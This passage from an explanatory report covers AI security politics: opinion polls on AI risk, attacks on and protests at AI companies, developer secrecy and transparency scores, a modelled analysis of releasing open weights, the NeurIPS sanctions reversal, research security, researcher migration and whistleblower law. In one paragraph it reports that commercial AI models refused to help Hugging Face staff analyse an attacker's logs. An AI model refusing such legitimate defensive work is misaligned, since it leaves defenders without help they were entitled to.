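| The risk that AI would destroy humanity was moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% | September |
| The risk of extinction was high | 33% | October |
| Extinction was likely | 27% | May to June |

It is easy to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Such questions also leave out other dangers. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

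Some poll questions are leading. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could become dangerous in the next few years, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63 per cent said yes. But a sponsor's interest doesn't make every result wrong. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on the issue, found 86 per cent support for independent standards.

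Respondents may know little about what they are judging. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July survey of 5,154 adults. Of these, 59 per cent said they understood AI, but the average score on a short quiz was 48 per cent. Majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation. These answers are good evidence that people want someone to control AI, but weak evidence of their views on particular legal measures.

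In securitization theory, a claim about danger succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Researchers can partly test this by showing different arguments to randomly assigned groups. YouGov did so in April 2023, asking about a proposed six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58 per cent among people shown no argument, 61 per cent among those shown an argument in favour, and 60 per cent among those shown arguments on both sides. Many people had probably already heard the arguments, or held a view that one more sentence could not change.

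Talk of an AI race can affect opinion more when it mentions the risk of war. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave 2,000 Americans different texts about AI competition with China. One made a nationalist case for winning, one warned that an arms race could lead to war, and one appealed to common humanity. People then rated two policies, more military investment in AI and cooperation with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Most groups supported the two about equally. Those who read about the risk of war favoured cooperation more clearly and were more likely to see the policies as alternatives.

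In a 2025 study of 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. The finding weakens the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. However, it concerns worry, and people who worry more about a danger don't necessarily support a new law against it.

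### Threats, attacks and protests

A few opponents of AI have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI had talked of harming staff. The group said it was committed to non-violence and had cut ties with him.

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. Federal prosecutors charged him with destroying property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes petrol bombs. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document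 that argued against AI and listed the names and addresses of people in the industry. The chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the man had meant to change public policy by force.

Police and prosecutors have responded more mildly to peaceful protesters, depending on where they stood. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent weeks on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. But police arrested members of Stop AI who blocked the doors of OpenAI's building in February 2025, and prosecutors charged them with offences including trespass. These are ordinary offences that would also apply outside a bank or an abortion clinic.

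The defendants wanted a jury to hear why they had done it. That November, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify. California law sometimes excuses a minor crime that prevents a greater, immediate harm, but only if the defendant had no adequate legal alternative. Protesters who could have stood a few metres from the door would find that hard to prove.

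## 2023 to 2026: effects on publication and careers

Few AI researchers have dealt with an investigator, but many now work under rules about what they may publish, whom they may work with and where they may travel. Governments wrote some of these rules because they feared spies and misuse, and companies wrote others because they feared competitors. The companies would probably have written theirs even if nobody had called AI a security matter.

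### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a breakdown of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware and training method, and cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later.

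In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to hold papers back until the work had gone into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025, current and former employees told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. They said the company was reluctant to publish findings that competitors could use or that made Google's own model look bad. These accounts suggest a commercial motive, but they come from a few unnamed people, and outsiders don't know how many papers Google has held back.

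The best counts come from academics who score developers on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether a company discloses what it pays the people who label its data.

| Round | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The first average appears in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and the other two in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The three averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit information instead of searching for it themselves, which probably raised the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that for 2025 they made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. These changes therefore account for some of the fall from 58 to 40.

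The subjects on which companies disclose least are better evidence of their motives than their average score. In 2025 these were training data and computing. Both a competitor and a foreign government could learn from details of how a company trains its models, so companies could have commercial or security reasons for secrecy about computing. Secrecy about data is harder to justify on security grounds, and developers have a legal reason for it, since authors and newspapers are suing them for copying their work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for the lowest score, although few people regard its product as a national security matter.

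Developers do publish a good deal about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic issue long "system cards" on the risks of new models and the tests they ran, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish similar reports. Bostrom favoured roughly this approach in 2017, with more openness about safety than about capabilities. It also suits the companies, because competitors gain little from their safety results.

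Security is a better explanation when a company limits who may use a model, because the limit reduces its sales. Limited releases can also have commercial motives, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity, but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request.

### Withholding the weights

Disputes about release are sharpest for open-weight models. The main security argument for withholding the weights is that once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall them or monitor their use, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards with further training.

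The case for releasing open models also rests partly on security. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, argued that the Pentagon could run open models on its own computers and hire any contractor to maintain them. With a closed model, it depends on the one company that holds the weights. Dahlgren called the evidence preliminary and recommended that the Pentagon measure the financial effects. The argument looked stronger after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026.

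The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of release a concrete example. The company's staff first tried commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. They then finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves, so no sensitive data left the company. One incident doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and a commercial provider could make emergency exceptions for people it has vetted.

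In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the dispute mathematically. The paper considers a laboratory that has built an AI model that can find flaws in software. If the laboratory keeps the weights, some people will still get an equally useful model by another route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, so withholding delays only those who have no such route.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If a group's rate is λ per year, its chance of finding one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. The main example uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic criminals won't search for a substitute, so their rate is close to zero. These rates give the following chances after one year.

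| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Has a substitute after a year if the laboratory withholds | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic criminals | Very long | About 0% | About 100 points |

Releasing the model adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, because more of those attackers would have found a substitute anyway. But it adds most for opportunistic criminals. The table is also based on the assumption that the model is equally useful to everyone. If the model is several times as useful to attackers as to defenders, release can favour the attackers even though they find substitutes faster.

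To value these effects, Commey adds up the benefits of access, subtracts the harm, and gives less weight to later years. Open release also receives a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. Commey then compares four policies, first in the main example and then across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
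|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights and control access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then release the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Release the weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Release the weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Early access for defenders, with a head start of 1.72 years, is narrowly the best option in the main example. A head start helps only if defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute. In the main example, defenders need about five months on average to do this, and they have about a 72 per cent chance of finishing in time. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would work only 11 per cent of the time.

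The percentages in the last column depend on ranges that Commey chose instead of estimating from data, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlling access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7 per cent with narrower ones. In the model, each group also finds substitutes independently, although one foreign release can supply everybody on the same day. Some people still can't use what they download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which few small hospitals own.

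The model is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But Commey points out that the gap between release dates isn't the time a particular attacker needs to get a working substitute. A developer that claims to be giving defenders more time should have to say which attackers it is delaying.

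Commey also explains why a company's decision to release or withhold a model's weights is poor evidence about security. Withholding weights protects subscription income even if it delays no attacker, and releasing them can hurt a competitor while the misuse harms other people. The US government has mostly left the choice to companies. A 2024 Commerce Department report under Biden advised against restricting open weights, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 supported open weights.

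### A sanctions list at NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026 the academic conference NeurIPS published a handbook saying it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more institutions than the law required NeurIPS to exclude, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SenseTime. Americans may not buy shares in some of these companies, but that ban doesn't prevent anyone from reviewing their papers.

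Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, describes three responses. The China Computer Federation told scientists not to submit papers or act as reviewers. The Chinese Association of Automation dropped NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for scientists to attend NeurIPS, and said papers accepted there would no longer count in applications to its programmes.

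NeurIPS reversed the rule four days after announcing it, apologized, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). The Transmitter reported that the new link leads to a narrower Treasury list. But in April the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers from the 2026 conference, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A Chinese scientist told the magazine that many colleagues would not submit because they feared for their careers at home.

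Chinese institutions had presented more papers than American ones at the previous NeurIPS, so a boycott could noticeably change the conference. Nobody has yet published a count of the submissions NeurIPS lost. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported that Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI, another AI conference that year, but that visa problems kept many of them away. IJCAI met in Germany, so American visa policy can't explain their absence.

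### Research security at universities

Since the China Initiative ended, American universities have acquired more formal duties. Under a 2021 presidential memorandum and a 2022 law, scientists applying for federal research money must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", such as one run by China that requires members to hide their participation. Universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must run a security programme that covers training, cybersecurity and foreign travel.

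Clearer forms make honest mistakes less likely, and confusing rules were a large part of the problem in the Hu and Chen cases. But every certification is a signed statement that a prosecutor could later call false. The rules restrict who may receive money but don't forbid anyone to publish unclassified research, so they comply with the letter of Reagan's directive, NSDD-189.

A 2023 Florida law requires public universities to get special approval before hiring anyone from China or six other countries who is not a permanent US resident. Two Chinese doctoral students and a professor challenged the law in court in 2024. Universities have also ended partnerships under pressure from Congress, including Georgia Tech's in Tianjin and Shenzhen and the University of Michigan's in Shanghai.

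Joint work by American and Chinese AI researchers peaked in 2019, according to an analysis of 1.4 million papers by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, described in The Wire China. The peak came just after the China Initiative began and just before the pandemic, so the count alone can't show how much either contributed to the decline. Other evidence is anecdotal. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worried about whether they should even give a talk in China. A professor at an American public university said applicants from Tsinghua and Peking, China's best-known universities, had become hard to find. They may have feared scrutiny or had better offers at home.

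### One student's choice

Rare investigations can affect many people. In an invented example, a Chinese doctoral student in the United States has one job offer from an American university and another from abroad. The student values the American job at 100 points if nothing goes wrong. An investigation would lower that value by 80 points through lost work, legal bills and perhaps the loss of a visa, even if it ended without charges.

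A 1 per cent chance of an investigation lowers the value of the American job from 100 points to 99.2, so the student leaves only if the foreign job is worth more than 99.2. If 1,000 such students have foreign offers spread evenly between 80 and 100 points, about 40 of them leave, and investigators later look into about ten of those who stay.

Suppose the students have read about Hu and Chen and believe the chance is 5 per cent, although it is still 1 per cent. Dropping a Chinese collaborator would halve the risk but lose them one point. If the risk were 5 per cent, halving it would save two points, so dropping the collaborator seems worthwhile. The American job is then worth 97 points to them.

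| Believed risk | Leave | Stay and keep the collaborator | Stay and drop the collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 960 | 0 |
| 5% | 150 | 0 | 850 |

In the second case investigators look into only about four people, but all 1,000 students have changed their plans or decided to leave. Real students would vary more, because they differ in how much they value a collaborator and how much they fear investigators. But when people can easily reduce a risk without moving, far more of them will give up a joint project than a career, so a count of departures would miss most of the loss.

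### Where researchers work

The best study of leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States found that most had stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019, in which 100 authors had studied at a Chinese university as undergraduates and were working or studying at an American institution. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year, similar to the long-term record for Chinese students who earn American doctorates, about 90 per cent of whom have stayed.

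The sample was only 100 people, so the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. These people were already successful in 2019, so they had better jobs to lose than most. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, went home and founded Moonshot AI, whose models many American start-ups now use.

Recruitment may have suffered more than retention. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Yet according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022. In the 2019 sample the figure was 27 per cent. China was training so many more researchers that its graduates could make up a growing share at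 institutions in both countries. Better jobs in China probably explain much of the growth there, and these figures don't measure how much American policy added.

Visa policy has been hard to predict. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students it links to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 of them were welcome. That September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, which he justified mainly as protection for American workers rather than as a security measure.

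The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies had tightened staff vetting because of Chinese espionage. Export rules can also affect foreign employees. The order on Fable 5, for example, covered those at Anthropic. If the US government required security clearances at frontier laboratories, the effect on foreign employees would be much larger, because generally only US citizens can get them.

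Some researchers object to the hostile language itself. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. He stayed in the field, so a count of people who left AI or the United States would not include him.

Other researchers have moved into government. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and by September 2026 he was on OpenAI's board. Such moves give governments expertise they can't easily develop on their own, but frontier developers pay far more, and officials who expect to return to industry may hesitate to offend a future employer. There is no good count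 of the people who have moved in either direction.

### China's limits on travel

China has restricted AI researchers' movements much more directly. Early in 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading researchers and executives against visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them.

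In March 2026 Chinese authorities stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought for $2 billion, from leaving the country (Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). By May, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that in September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

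Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list of the people affected. However, rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 are public. They allow authorities to stop people from leaving the country on suspicion of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security" (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). The rules cover far more people than AI researchers, and they alarmed ordinary citizens too.

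The travel limits may keep some secrets in China, but they also give ambitious students a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. They might also make a Chinese researcher in California hesitate to take a job at home. Some of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States may eventually remain there as much because of Chinese policy as American policy.

### Resignations and whistleblowers

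On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, explained in a post on X why he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and called for more coordination and perhaps a temporary pause. The post received more than 125 million views.

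Coxon resigned after only four months at Anthropic. Employees receive their first shares after six months, so he left before receiving any and could say that he had nothing to gain from the company's success. He feared what competition would lead to, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider believed, but not of any particular misconduct.

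Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter that these laws were insufficient, because no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. OpenAI had also made departing staff promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists revealed it.

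California's SB 53 closes part of the gap. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in their own company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

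The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover a wider range of workers, including contractors, and would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor. Federal law already lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. None of these protections clearly covers a researcher who warns the public on social media while still employed, and Coxon had resigned before he posted.
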